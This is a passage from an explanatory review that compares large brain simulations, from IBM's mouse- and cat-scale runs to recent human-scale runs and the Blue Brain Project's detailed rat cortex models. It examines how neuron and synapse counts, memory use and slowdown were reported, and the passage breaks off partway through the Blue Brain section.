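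Delivering spikes to synapses takes much more time than updating neurons if the ratio of the two terms, (c_P/c_U)·F·p·dt, is much greater than 1. Brette and colleagues assume a firing rate of 1 Hz, 10,000 synapses per neuron and a step of 0.1 milliseconds, which makes F·p·dt equal to 1. Since an update usually takes longer than a delivery, they conclude that updating the neurons would probably take most of the time, even with a realistic number of synapses.

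IBM's mouse-scale network, by contrast, has eight synaptic events per neuron update at 1 Hz, given 8,000 synapses per neuron and a one-millisecond step. At the actual run's firing rate of 4.95 Hz, it has about 40. A step of 0.1 milliseconds would reduce the figure at 1 Hz to 0.8. The claim that synapses dominate the computation therefore depends partly on the coarse step that IBM's group chose, and on a neuron model that tolerates such a step.

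STDP adds to the synaptic computation because the program visits a synapse when the receiving neuron fires as well as when a spike arrives, which adds another F·N·p visits per model second. The formula leaves out the time that processors spend on messages and on waiting for one another, because Brette and colleagues analyzed only programs that run on a single processor.

### The runs

IBM's group reported the half-cortex and mouse-scale runs in February 2007 and the rat-scale run in November.

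| Network | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Total synapses | Processors | Memory | Computing time | Firing rate | Computing time per model second, per Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a mouse cortex | 8 million | 6,300 | 50 billion | 4,096 | 1 TB | 10 s for 1 s | 1 Hz | 10 s |
| Mouse scale | 16.4 million | 8,000 | 131 billion | 8,192 | 4 TB | 168 s for 5 s | 4.95 Hz | 7 s |
| Mouse scale without STDP | 16.4 million | 8,000 | 131 billion | 8,192 | 4 TB | 75 s for 5 s | 4.95 Hz | 3 s |
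| Mouse scale, doubled synapses | 16.4 million | 16,000 | 262 billion | 16,384 | 8 TB | 265 s for 5 s | 5 Hz | 11 s |
| Rat scale | 55 million | about 8,000 | 442 billion | 32,768 | 8 TB | – | – | 9 s |

The half-cortex network had fewer synapses per neuron than the 8,000 that Modha gives for a mouse, probably because the machine had too little memory. With 8,000 per neuron, the network would have had 64 billion synapses. The machine's terabyte of memory would have provided about 17 bytes for each, even if none of it held neurons, messages or the program.

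Modha's later page lists this network as having 50 million synapses. That must be a mistake for 50 billion, since 8 million neurons with 6,300 synapses each would have 50.4 billion in total.

The runs with and without STDP give the cleanest comparison in the table, because Ananthanarayanan and Modha changed nothing else. STDP raised the computing time from 75 to 168 seconds, a factor of 2.2. This is close to what the formula suggests if a second visit to each synapse takes about as long as the first. The small excess may come from calculating the new strength and writing it back to memory.

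The run with doubled synapses fits the formula less well. Ananthanarayanan and Modha doubled both the number of synapses per neuron and the number of processors, so each processor still held 16 million synapses but half as many neurons. The firing rate was nearly the same, so each processor had almost the same number of synaptic events to deliver and fewer neurons to update. The run should have taken slightly less time, but it took 58 per cent more. Something the formula leaves out must have grown with the number of processors, most likely the communication between them or the time they spent waiting for one another. Ananthanarayanan and Modha do not break down the run time, so the cause is uncertain.

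Modha (2007) summarised the largest run for a conference audience in *Supercomputing 2007*. The run had 3.4 times as many synapses as the mouse-scale network and used four times as many processors. It needed 9 seconds per hertz, but would have needed less than 6 if the time per event had stayed the same. C2 could therefore use a machine four times as large, though with some loss of efficiency. This is a good result for a program in which any processor may have to send spikes to many others at every step.

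### Why the speed is "per hertz"

A more active network takes longer to simulate, so Ananthanarayanan and Modha divided the computing time by the average firing rate to compare runs at different rates. The mouse-scale run took 168 seconds to simulate 5 seconds of activity, or 33.6 seconds per model second. Dividing that by the average firing rate of 4.95 Hz gives 6.8, which they rounded to 7.

The mouse-scale network ran 34 times slower than real time, not seven times, as the result might suggest. At that speed, simulating an hour of learning would have taken nearly a day and a half. Modha described the rat-scale run as "near real-time", but it took 9 seconds to simulate one second for each hertz of firing rate. At 4 Hz, the rate researchers assume in energy budgets for rodent cortex, it would have run about 36 times slower than real time.

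Dividing by the firing rate also underestimates the time a network firing at 1 Hz would take, because not all of the computing time is proportional to the rate. Even if no neuron fires, C2 performs 16.4 billion neuron updates per model second and runs the joint operation at the end of every step.

The half-cortex run gives a rough idea of how long the mouse-scale network would have taken at 1 Hz, because it did fire at that rate and had almost as many neurons per processor (1,953 compared with 2,000). If the fixed work and each synaptic event took the same time in both runs, the results imply about 5.7 seconds of fixed work per model second, plus a little over a third of a microsecond for each synaptic event on a processor. The mouse-scale network would then have needed about 11 seconds per model second at 1 Hz, not 7. But two runs are too few to test these values, because some pair of values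 will fit almost any two runs. The same values also predict at most 34 seconds per model second for the network with 16,000 synapses per neuron, which took 53. The estimate therefore shows only that the fixed work may not have been small.

Ananthanarayanan and Modha largely set the firing rate themselves by stimulating every neuron in the mouse-scale network four times per second, strongly enough to make it fire each time. This stimulation probably caused about four-fifths of the spikes, with the network's own connections producing the rest. They timed the simulation only while the network's activity was stable, because under other settings the firing died out or grew uncontrollably.

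### Memory, messages and arithmetic

Before describing C2, Modha estimated the computing resources a rat-scale network would need, assuming that every neuron fires once per second and that the simulation runs in real time. The estimate is based on 448 billion synapses, slightly more than the 442 billion in the network the group ran.

Synapses account for most of the load on the machine's memory, processors and network. The memory has to hold 448 billion synapses but only 55 million neurons. Even at 1,000 bytes each, which is typical for NEST according to Helias and colleagues, the neurons would need 55 gigabytes, less than one per cent of the machine's 8 terabytes. The processors have to carry out 896 billion synaptic updates per second, two for each synapse, compared with 55 billion neuron updates. If every synaptic event is a separate message, the network between the processors has to carry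 448 billion messages per second.

Modha then divided the machine's resources by these numbers. A BlueGene/L with 32,768 processors had 8 terabytes of memory and a nominal capacity of 92 teraFLOPS, or 92 trillion operations per second. Each node could send and receive 1.05 gigabytes per second. Modha concluded that a near-real-time simulation would be possible if the software used no more than 16 bytes of memory per synapse, 175 operations per synapse per second, and 66 bytes per message. These were targets for the programmers, not measurements of C2. Each target leaves a margin. For example, at 16 bytes per synapse, the synapses fill about four-fifths of the memory.

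The published figures for the runs show how much hardware C2 needed. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest comparing large simulations by synaptic updates per second and computation per synapse, and both can be calculated from these figures. The table below counts only the arrival of a spike as a synaptic event, not the second visit that STDP requires. It assumes that every processor had the same nominal speed as those in the rat-scale machine, 2.8 billion operations per second.

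| Network | Memory available per synapse | Nominal capacity | Synaptic events per second of computing | Nominal flops per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a mouse cortex | 22 bytes | 11.5 teraFLOPS | 5 billion | 2,300 |
| Mouse scale | 34 bytes | 23 teraFLOPS | 19 billion | 1,200 |
| Mouse scale without STDP | 34 bytes | 23 teraFLOPS | 43 billion | 530 |
| Mouse scale, doubled synapses | 34 bytes | 46 teraFLOPS | 25 billion | 1,900 |
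| Rat scale | 20 bytes | 92 teraFLOPS | 49 billion | 1,900 |

The mouse-scale run simulated 5 seconds of activity in 131 billion synapses at a firing rate of 4.95 Hz, which amounts to 3.24 trillion synaptic events. The machine processed them in 168 seconds, or 19 billion per second. At 23 trillion operations per second, that is about 1,200 operations per event.

The figures for memory per synapse are upper limits, because they divide each machine's total memory by the number of synapses, and some of that memory held neurons, messages and the program. They vary mostly because the machines had different amounts of memory per processor. The three runs with 34 bytes per synapse had 512 megabytes per processor, and the other two had 256. The earlier half-cortex run used at most 22 bytes per synapse, so the mouse-scale network probably did not need all of its 4 terabytes. At 16 bytes per synapse,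 it would have fitted into 2 terabytes.

The figure of 1,200 to 2,300 operations per synaptic event is what the machine could nominally have performed in the time C2 took, not the arithmetic C2 did. An Izhikevich neuron takes 13 operations per millisecond, and at 1 Hz it receives eight synaptic events in that time, so the neuron updates add fewer than two operations per event. Delivering the event takes one or two additions, and Helias and colleagues report that STDP requires only a few more operations each time. A generous estimate of the total is therefore a few tens of operations per event, which is at most a few per cent of the nominal capacity and perhaps less than one per cent.

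Most of the rest of the time probably went to moving data. To deliver one event, the processor fetches the record of one synapse, adds a number and, with STDP, writes back a new strength. A neuron's 8,000 targets are scattered across many processors and throughout each processor's memory, so the next record is often not stored nearby. Helias and colleagues point out that most supercomputer makers aim for the highest floating-point performance, whereas neural network simulations need a lot of memory and fast access to it. A computer with the same nominal speed but faster memory might well have run C2 faster.

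This also explains how IBM's group could meet Modha's memory target but miss his speed target. The rat-scale network fit into 8 terabytes, so its synapses cannot have taken much more than 16 bytes each. To run in real time at 1 Hz, C2 would have had to handle each synaptic event in the time the machine nominally needs for about 200 operations, but it took nine times as long.

Software can reduce the number of messages much more easily than it can reduce memory or computation. Every synapse needs a place in memory, because STDP gives each one its own strength, and the program has to visit the synapse whenever a spike arrives. But 80 synapses in the same group can share one notice that a neuron has fired. At 1 Hz, the mouse-scale network therefore needs at most 1.6 billion notices per model second instead of 131 billion messages, even before C2 combines notices going to the same processor.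 A program with this wiring would have needed far less than the 66 bytes that Modha allowed for every synaptic event.

### Random groups in place of a mouse's wiring

In the wiring that made this saving possible, the computer chose each group's 100 target groups at random instead of copying a mouse's connections. About 80 per cent of the groups were excitatory and the rest inhibitory. Those proportions match the cortex, as does the number of synapses per neuron. The network had no layers and no areas for sight or touch, and because the groups had no positions, its delays did not depend on distance. In a real cortex, the probability that two neurons are connected falls with distance over a few hundred micrometres, as Helias and colleagues note. Modha was open about these limits. The page answers "No" to the question of whether the rat-scale model is a rat brain, and describes any simulation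 as a kind of cartoon.

Random wiring could have made the simulation harder to run than realistic wiring would have. Helias and colleagues call it the worst case for memory, because a random list of connections has no regularities that a program could use to compress it, and because every processor may have to exchange spikes with every other. With realistic wiring, a programmer could put neighbouring neurons on the same processor and keep many of their spikes there. Random wiring does help speed in one way, by spreading the work evenly over the processors.

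In IBM's network, all 500 neurons in a group shared the same 100 target groups, so a spike had to reach at most 100 of the 8,192 processors. If each neuron had chosen its 8,000 targets independently at random, a spike would have had to reach about 5,100. Real cortical neurons are not organised into blocks with identical lists of targets, so a mouse's actual wiring might require more messages than IBM's network did, despite having more local connections. None of the 2007 runs used measured wiring, so they cannot show whether it would.

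The network's 32,768 groups also divided evenly among the processors in each machine, because both numbers were powers of two. Each processor received four groups in the mouse-scale run and two in the run with doubled synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom observed in 2008 that researchers generally fitted the size and structure of their networks to the computers they had, gaining speed but losing generality. To simulate a particular animal's wiring, the programmers would have had to fit the software to the brain.

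## What larger neuron counts did and did not measure

A simulation run a year before IBM's mouse-scale network also had more neurons than a mouse's cortex. In 2006 Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm simulated 22 million neurons on a BlueGene/L, the type of supercomputer that IBM's group later used. Each neuron had six compartments, which gave it more biological detail than IBM's two-variable cells. But each had only about 500 synapses, for a total of 11 billion, a twelfth of the number in IBM's network. One second of activity took 5,942 seconds to compute, compared with 34 seconds for IBM's mouse-scale run.

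Djurfeldt's network had a third more neurons than IBM's but one-twelfth as many synapses. Neurons and synapses share the same memory, so a machine with room for 131 billion synapses can hold 16 million neurons with 8,000 synapses each, or 262 million neurons with 500 each. A programmer can therefore reach a record neuron count by giving each neuron fewer connections.

Fewer connections also change how the network behaves. Suppose a neuron has K inputs, each of which fires at random r times per second and adds J to the neuron's voltage. The average input per second is KJr, and its standard deviation is J√(Kr). If a modeller cuts K from 8,000 to 500 and makes each synapse 16 times stronger to compensate, the average stays the same but the standard deviation grows fourfold. This noisier input may make the neurons fire in different patterns even if their average rate is right.

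### Generating connections instead of storing them

The largest neuron count of the period came from a cluster of only 27 processors. Eugene Izhikevich, who designed the two-variable neuron model, finished simulating 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion synapses on 27 October 2005, according to a statement from his website copied in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*. The network represented a sheet of cortex 300 millimetres square and parts of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days, about 4.3 million times slower than real time.

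A quadrillion synapses at ten bytes each would fill 10,000 terabytes, or 370 terabytes for each processor. Izhikevich's program regenerated the connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them.

The method relies on a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. When neuron 507 fires, for example, the program can use 507 as the seed, take the first number in the sequence as a target neuron, the second as the strength of the synapse and the third as its delay, and continue until it has all 10,000 targets. It then delivers the spike and discards the list. The next time neuron 507 fires, the program generates the same list again, so the wiring stays fixed even though the computer never holds more than a tiny part of it at once.

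Regenerating synapses from a seed rules out stored learning, because a strength that STDP has changed depends on past spikes, and no seed contains that history. The program would have to store every changed strength, and since STDP soon reaches almost every synapse, it would end up storing the long list that the method was meant to avoid. A modeller could let a small set of synapses learn and regenerate the rest, but then only that set could store learning. A description of the project on Acamedia's *large brain simulations* confirms that the human-sized network had the same anatomy as a smaller predecessor "but no plasticity".

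A modeller can regenerate a network from a seed if a few statistical rules define it, but a map of one animal's actual connections can't be regenerated this way and must be stored in memory. Regeneration is therefore also of little use for emulating a particular brain.

Izhikevich's simulation was enormously slow mostly because he had so few processors. If his neurons fired about once a second, each processor handled about 8.6 million synaptic events per second of computing, compared with 2.4 million in IBM's mouse-scale run, which used much slower processors. His neuron model reduced the arithmetic, but with 10,000 synapses per neuron, the connections must have been the larger obstacle. He nevertheless agreed in a 2013 Xconomy interview, *Reverse Engineering the Mind with Brain Corp. CEO Eugene Izhikevich*, that the model had made it possible to simulate a human-sized brain.

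Graphics processors (GPUs) later made the idea attractive again, because they do arithmetic quickly and have little memory. James Knight and Thomas Nowotny used it in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity* (2021) to run a model of the macaque monkey's visual cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, on a single GPU. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues stored every synapse of the same model in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025). This required 32 GPUs, or at least eight of a newer type with 64 gigabytes of memory each, and the 32-GPU version ran about 15 times slower than real time.

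In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a regenerating simulator they built for LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. In a test on 144 LineShine nodes, regeneration and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of the original. They apply regeneration only to static synapses, whose strengths do not change during a run.

### The cat-scale runs and Markram's objection

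IBM's group stored synapses that could change through learning, so memory limited the size of its networks. *The cat is out of the bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) described two runs of the C2 simulator on Dawn, a BlueGene/P supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. One network had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, and the other had 900 million neurons and 9 trillion synapses. Both filled the machine, and the first had nearly twice as many neurons only because each neuron had about 5,500 synapses instead of 10,000.

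The memory comes to about 16 bytes per synapse, the limit Modha had set for the rat-scale network two years earlier. The group estimated that a cat's cortex has almost a billion neurons and more than six trillion synapses, so the first network had more of both.

Berkeley Lab (2009), whose researcher Horst Simon took part in the work, announced the result as the "first near real-time cortical simulation" of this size. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) surveys earlier runs and lists a slowdown of 643 times for each hertz of firing rate. At 1 Hz, simulating one second of activity would have taken almost 11 minutes. The survey also lists an average rate of 19.1 Hz. If both figures describe the same run, each simulated second took nearly three and a half hours.

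On those numbers, C2 handled about 14 billion synaptic events per second of computing. In the 2007 rat-scale run, it had handled 49 billion on less than a quarter as many processors. Part of the difference must come from the time step, which IBM's group had shortened from 1 millisecond to 0.1, so every neuron needed ten times as many updates. The new model also had more elaborate synapses, and it ran much further from real time than its predecessors.

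Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, objected within a week of the announcement. He led the Blue Brain Project, which was simulating a small piece of rat cortex with branching neurons, also on IBM computers. According to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, his colleagues know him best for experiments on how the delay between two neurons' spikes changes the synapse between them. IBM's network used this timing-based learning rule, which Markram had helped to discover.

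In an open letter to IBM's chief technology officer, Markram called the cat claim a hoax. He argued that IBM had only connected a large number of points, which had no branches, no realistic ion channels and only trivial synapses, and that the result was less complex than an ant's brain. He added that researchers had run such networks for decades, and that making them larger required only a big enough computer. He pointed out that Izhikevich's 2005 network had been more than 60 times larger than IBM's.

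IBM's press release, as quoted in IEET's *IBM Moves Closer to Creating Computer Based on Insights from the Brain*, described a simulation that "exceeds the scale of a cat cortex". IEET's commentary added that the network had neither the structures nor the connections of a cat's brain. That is slightly too harsh on the larger network, because IBM's group based its pattern of connections between cortical layers on anatomical measurements. But the measurements were averages for types of neuron, and nobody had mapped the individual connections in any cat's brain.

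Markram was right that the neurons were simple, but IBM had not claimed otherwise. His objection to the publicity was stronger. Berkeley Lab described the result as significant progress toward a computer that "simulates and emulates" the brain's abilities for perception, action and cognition, and a count of neurons and synapses is not evidence of such progress. Markram also assumed that a network of point neurons is trivial, which no one had shown. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much of a neuron's detail a network needs.

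IBM's cat-scale run can be compared with Izhikevich's simulation only by neuron count. IBM's computer held 8.87 trillion synapses in memory and could change each one separately, while Izhikevich's held almost none of its quadrillion synapses at any moment. The cat-scale run was therefore a much larger test of how much a machine can store and update.

### Half a trillion neurons on a simulated chip

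Three years later IBM's group reported a network with six times as many neurons as a human brain. Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012), in *10¹⁴*, simulated 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses on Sequoia, a BlueGene/Q with 1.57 million processor cores and 1.5 petabytes of memory. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time. The group timed 500 one-millisecond steps, so a full experiment covered half a second of activity.

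The units in this network were parts of TrueNorth, a chip IBM was designing. A TrueNorth core has 256 neurons and a grid of 256 by 256 points where an input line can connect to a neuron. The simulation contained 2.084 billion cores, and multiplying that by the 65,536 points in each grid gives 137 trillion, the reported number of synapses. That number therefore seems to include every possible connection, whether or not the network used it. Each neuron has about 260 of these connection points, while a neuron in the cortex has thousands of synapses.

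The number of synapses was a goal in itself. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the work and wanted an architecture with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, a synapse count close to common estimates for a human brain. Popular Science's *Simulated Brain Ramps Up To Include 100 Trillion Synapses* (2012) mistakenly reported DARPA's target of 10 billion neurons as the number Sequoia had simulated.

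Wong and colleagues wrote, "we have not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain." Modha (2012) repeated this under the heading "Clarification". The group used the simulator, Compass, to check the chip's design, estimate its power consumption and try out applications before the hardware existed. A run of this size was good evidence that Compass could simulate a very large system of chips.

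Modha also listed the machines used for the group's runs. Between February 2007 and October 2012, their memory grew 1,500-fold, from 1 terabyte to 1.5 petabytes, while the number of simulated synapses grew about 2,700-fold and the number of neurons about 66,000-fold. Neurons grew faster than synapses because the number of synapses per neuron fell from 6,300 to about 260. At 6,300 synapses per neuron, the 137 trillion synapses in the October 2012 run would have been enough for only 22 billion neurons.

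### Runs on the K computer

In 2013 a team led by Markus Diesmann and Abigail Morrison used the NEST simulator on Japan's K computer to run 1.73 billion neurons with 10.4 trillion synapses, or about 6,000 each. One second of activity took 40 minutes on 82,944 processors, according to Medical Design Briefs' *supercomputer used to create giant neuronal network simulation*. DV Hardware puts the memory in use at about a petabyte, which is some 96 bytes per synapse, or six times as much as in the cat-scale run. (The survey by Lu and colleagues lists a slightly larger network on the same number of nodes, with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, at 2,482 seconds per model second.)

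Medical Design Briefs describes the network as 1 per cent of the brain's, but it had 2 per cent of the neurons in a human brain. It had about 10 per cent of the synapses if a human brain has 100 trillion, and 1 per cent only if it has a quadrillion, the figure Izhikevich used. The percentage hardly matters for the team's stated purpose, which was to find the limits of its software and of the machine.

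One of those limits depended more on the number of neurons than on the number of synapses. Every processor had to check whether each arriving spike was relevant to it, and Diesmann told R&D World that doing this efficiently took one bit of memory per processor for every neuron in the network. That is 125 megabytes on each processor for a billion neurons and almost 11 gigabytes for 86 billion, when a node of the K computer had 16 gigabytes. More recent simulators avoid the problem by listing on each processor only the neurons that have targets there. Golosio and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both use versions of this method.

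A later simulation on the K computer gives some idea of how realistic wiring affects speed, which IBM's random groups left open. It had 6.04 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses, with connections that depended on the distance between neurons. According to Lu and colleagues, it took 322 seconds to simulate one second of activity at 4 Hz on 63,504 nodes. It had more than twice as many synapses as the NEST network and took less than a seventh of the time. Local connections probably helped, but the two runs also used different software, so the wiring may explain only part of the difference.

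The same survey lists a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, which ran on the K computer 416 times slower than real time. That is most of the neurons in a human brain. But neurons in the cerebellum have only about 85 synapses on average, according to Lu and colleagues, so a network of that size with realistic connections needs fewer than 6 trillion synapses, which is fewer than the cat-scale network had.

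### Human-scale runs from Shanghai and Shenzhen

In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), Lu, Du and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, the full human count, on 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each. They took the layout from brain scans of one person, Jianfeng Feng, the project's senior author. The scans gave the amount of grey matter in each small block of the brain and estimates of how strongly the blocks connect. Within those limits, the program chose the individual connections at random. All the neurons were leaky integrate-and-fire cells.

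The simulation was fast for its size. Computing one second of activity took 65 seconds at an average firing rate of 7 Hz, 78.8 seconds at 15 Hz and 118.8 seconds at 30 Hz. The firing rate rose more than fourfold but the computing time less than twofold, so a large part of the work did not depend on spikes. Dividing computing time by firing rate, as IBM's group did, would give 9 seconds per hertz for the quietest run and 4 for the busiest, so the slowest run would look the fastest.

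The number of synapses is less clear. Lu and colleagues report 47.8 trillion, or about 560 per neuron. They also state that neurons receive an average of 100 inputs in the cerebellum and 1,000 elsewhere. With 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum and 17 billion elsewhere, that adds up to 23.9 trillion, almost exactly half the reported total. They may have counted each connection twice because it acts through two kinds of receptor. Memory is tight on either count. The GPUs had 224 terabytes in total, which is less than 5 bytes per synapse if there were 47.8 trillion. Golosio and colleagues write that the Fudan simulator does not store information on individual synapses, whereas the Fudan group describes tables that list each neuron's connections.

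Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a human neuron can have up to 10,000 synapses, and they estimate that ten times the synapse density would require about nine times the hardware. Their simulation also left out learning and the delays between neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulations near human scale as feasibility studies with "simplified biophysical assumptions", a description that fits Lu and colleagues' simulation well.

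The Fudan group first fitted a much smaller network, with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, to the brain scans, and then used the fitted values in the large one. The larger network could still match the scans. This is useful to modellers, but such a match is not evidence that the model needs 86 billion neurons.

In September 2026 Feng and colleagues reported a simulation with the same number of neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about 1,160 per neuron, on 18,432 nodes of LineShine. The neurons were again leaky integrate-and-fire cells with fixed synapses. The team left out plasticity because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. The network needed at least 4,608 nodes, whose combined memory is 2.7 petabytes, or 27 bytes per synapse. It might therefore have fitted on the machine even without regeneration.

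The simulation sustained 24.4 petaFLOPS, about 1 per cent of the nodes' nominal capacity. Computation in the main phase took 2,867 to 2,930 seconds, depending on the number of nodes, and communication that did not overlap with it added to that time. Feng and colleagues do not say how many seconds of activity they simulated, so the slowdown cannot be calculated. It would be roughly 2,900-fold or somewhat more for one second of activity, and a tenth of that for ten seconds.

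### Fugaku and JUPITER

RIKEN's *Fugaku Showcase* (2026), a set of slides about the Japanese research institute's exhibits at Expo 2025 in Osaka, has the heading "Human-Scale Brain Simulation of 86 Billion Neurons Using Fugaku". The run it reports had 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses, in the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum. That is about half the human neuron count, with some 780 synapses per neuron. The result dates from a 2022 conference, and the slides state no slowdown for it. The figure of 86 billion describes what the researchers aim to simulate. (Fugaku's 2025 mouse cortex is a separate project, with far fewer and more detailed neurons.)

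The gap between the network in the headline and the one that ran was even larger for JUPITER, a new supercomputer in Germany. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that a team had demonstrated that JUPITER could run a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, comparable to the human cortex. Those numbers are a projection in the paper by Golosio and colleagues. The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, about 1 per cent of the projected neurons and 3 per cent of the synapses. It ran on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy.

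Golosio and colleagues based the projection on a partial test. The rules at Leonardo's computing centre prevented larger runs, so they had four GPUs build their own shares of a much bigger network, as though thousands of others were building the rest. This showed how much memory each GPU would need and how long construction would take. But no spikes could travel through the network with the rest of it missing, so the test could not measure the slowdown. The projected network also has fewer synapses per neuron than their test network, which has 11,250. At that density, 20 billion neurons would have 225 trillion synapses, more than twice the number in the projection.

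### What a claim of scale should report

A dash means the source gives no figure for the slowdown, though Golosio and colleagues plot it for the Leonardo runs. Synapse counts are as reported, including the doubtful totals for Compass and the Fudan run.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1 quadrillion, regenerated | almost 10,000 | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
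| Djurfeldt and colleagues, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | 500 | BlueGene/L | 5,942 |
| IBM, mouse scale, 2007 | 16.4 million | 131 billion | 8,000 | 8,192 processors, 4 TB | 34 |
| IBM, cat scale, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | 5,500 | 147,456 processors, 144 TB | 643 per Hz |
| IBM, Compass, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 260 | 1.57 million cores, 1.5 PB | 1,542 |
| K computer, NEST, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 6,000 | 82,944 processors, 1 PB | 2,400 |
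| Fudan University | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | 14,012 GPUs, 224 TB | 65 to 119 |
| Fugaku, 2022 | 45 billion | 35 trillion | 780 | Fugaku | – |
| Leonardo, 2025 | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | 11,250 | 1,024 GPUs, 66 TB | – |
| LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,160 | 18,432 nodes, 10.6 PB | – |

No single column puts these runs in a sensible order. The Leonardo network has fewer neurons than any other since 2009 but the most realistic number of synapses for each. To make a claim of scale that others can check, a research group would need to publish at least the following:

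- The number of neurons in each brain region, because the cerebellum can supply most of a human total with few synapses, and the number of compartments or variables in each neuron.
- The number of synapses per neuron and what counts as one synapse. Readers also need to know whether the computer stores each synapse or regenerates it, and whether its strength can change.
- The source of the wiring, which may be random choice, averages from anatomy or scans, or a map of individual connections.
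- The time step, the average firing rate and the length of activity simulated.
- The slowdown at that firing rate, without dividing by the rate.
- The number of processors and the memory the simulation used, as well as what the machine had.
- The size of the largest network that actually ran, separately from any projection.

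## Rodent cortex simulated with branching neurons

In nearly all the runs with billions of neurons, each neuron was a point. Other neuroscientists have simulated less tissue in more detail, giving each neuron branches, several kinds of ion channel, and synapses at particular places on its dendrites. Most of their methods come from Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project, which modelled rat cortex at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. In 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated the whole mouse cortex with branching neurons, though simpler ones than Markram's.

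### From one column to eight regions

The Blue Brain Project first aimed to simulate a column of rat cortex with 10,000 neurons, a block about half a millimetre wide that runs through all the layers. In 2006 the project had a BlueGene/L with 8,192 processors, as many as IBM's group used for its mouse-scale run a year later. The project had roughly one neuron per processor, while IBM's group put 2,000 on each.

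*Reconstruction and simulation of neocortical microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) described a larger version with about 31,000 neurons. It represents 0.29 cubic millimetres of the touch area in a two-week-old rat. Its 37 million synapses form 8 million connections, so two connected neurons share four or five synapses on average. Each neuron has only about 1,200 synapses, because most of a cortical neuron's inputs come from outside such a small block. In *Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE* (2022), Borges, Moreira and colleagues, who were outside the project, used its public data to rebuild the circuit in different software, which nobody could do with IBM's C2 runs.

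In 2024 the project released a model about 140 times larger, which Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*. It has 4.2 million neurons across eight subregions of the rat's touch cortex and 13.2 billion synapses, or about 3,100 per neuron. Of these synapses, 9.1 billion are local and 4.1 billion connect more distant places.

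The project's computers grew much less than its models. The first BlueGene/L had a nominal capacity of about 23 teraFLOPS. By 2015 the project was using a BlueGene/Q with about 0.84 petaFLOPS. The next machine, Blue Brain 5, was an HPE SGI 8600 and ran later simulations of the 31,000-neuron circuit, according to *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity*. Isbister and colleagues do not name the computer that simulated the 4.2 million neurons, but it was probably Blue Brain 5.

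HPE gave Blue Brain 5's peak performance as 1.06 petaFLOPS when it announced the system in 2018. A published figure of 0.8 teraFLOPS must be wrong, since the project's first machine was nearly 30 times faster than that. The wrong figure may be the BlueGene/Q's, with "tera" in place of "peta".

### Building the tissue

A model of this kind starts from a digital atlas, which gives the outline of the region and its layers. The modellers fill each layer with cells at the densities anatomists have estimated for each cell type. Isbister and colleagues distinguish 60 types by shape.

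The project then gave each model neuron the branching shape of one of 1,017 neurons that anatomists had traced from real tissue, or a statistical variant of one, and turned it to point towards the surface of the cortex. One traced cell therefore served as the pattern for about 4,000 model neurons.

A neuron's traced shape does not show which ion channels its membrane contains, so modellers infer the channels from the cell's behaviour. They inject current into a real neuron in a slice of tissue and record features such as its firing frequency and the width of its spikes. An evolutionary algorithm then tries many sets of channel densities in the model neuron, keeps the sets that come closest to the recording, varies them and tries again. The project did this for a subset of cells and copied the densities to others of the same electrical type, discarding copies that behaved too differently from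 the recordings. Different sets of densities can produce much the same behaviour, so a good fit does not prove that the real neuron has those densities.

The synapses are also more detailed than IBM's, which had little more than a strength and a delay. Each synapse here has a small pool of vesicles, the packets that hold the chemical transmitter, and releases them at random, so the same spike may have a large effect one time and none the next. At many synapses, a second spike soon after the first has less effect because the pool has not refilled. This temporary weakening is not a form of learning. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* describes three sources of noise in the 2015 model, all needed to match recordings from cells in slices.

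To set the strength of a type of connection, the project simulated 50 pairs of connected neurons 35 times each. It compared the voltage changes in the receiving neurons with recordings from real pairs, adjusted the synapses and repeated the test. Across 27 types of connection, the average simulated responses correlated with the recorded ones at r = 0.99. This is less impressive than it looks, because recordings from connected pairs are so scarce that the project used the same ones to set the synapses and to check them.

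Because data were scarce, the project also had to mix sources. The rat model includes data from mice, from animals of different ages, and from neighbouring parts of the cortex. Isbister and colleagues defend this as normal practice, citing a review in which all 19 data-driven models of rodent circuits were built from mixed sources to some degree.

### Wiring by overlap

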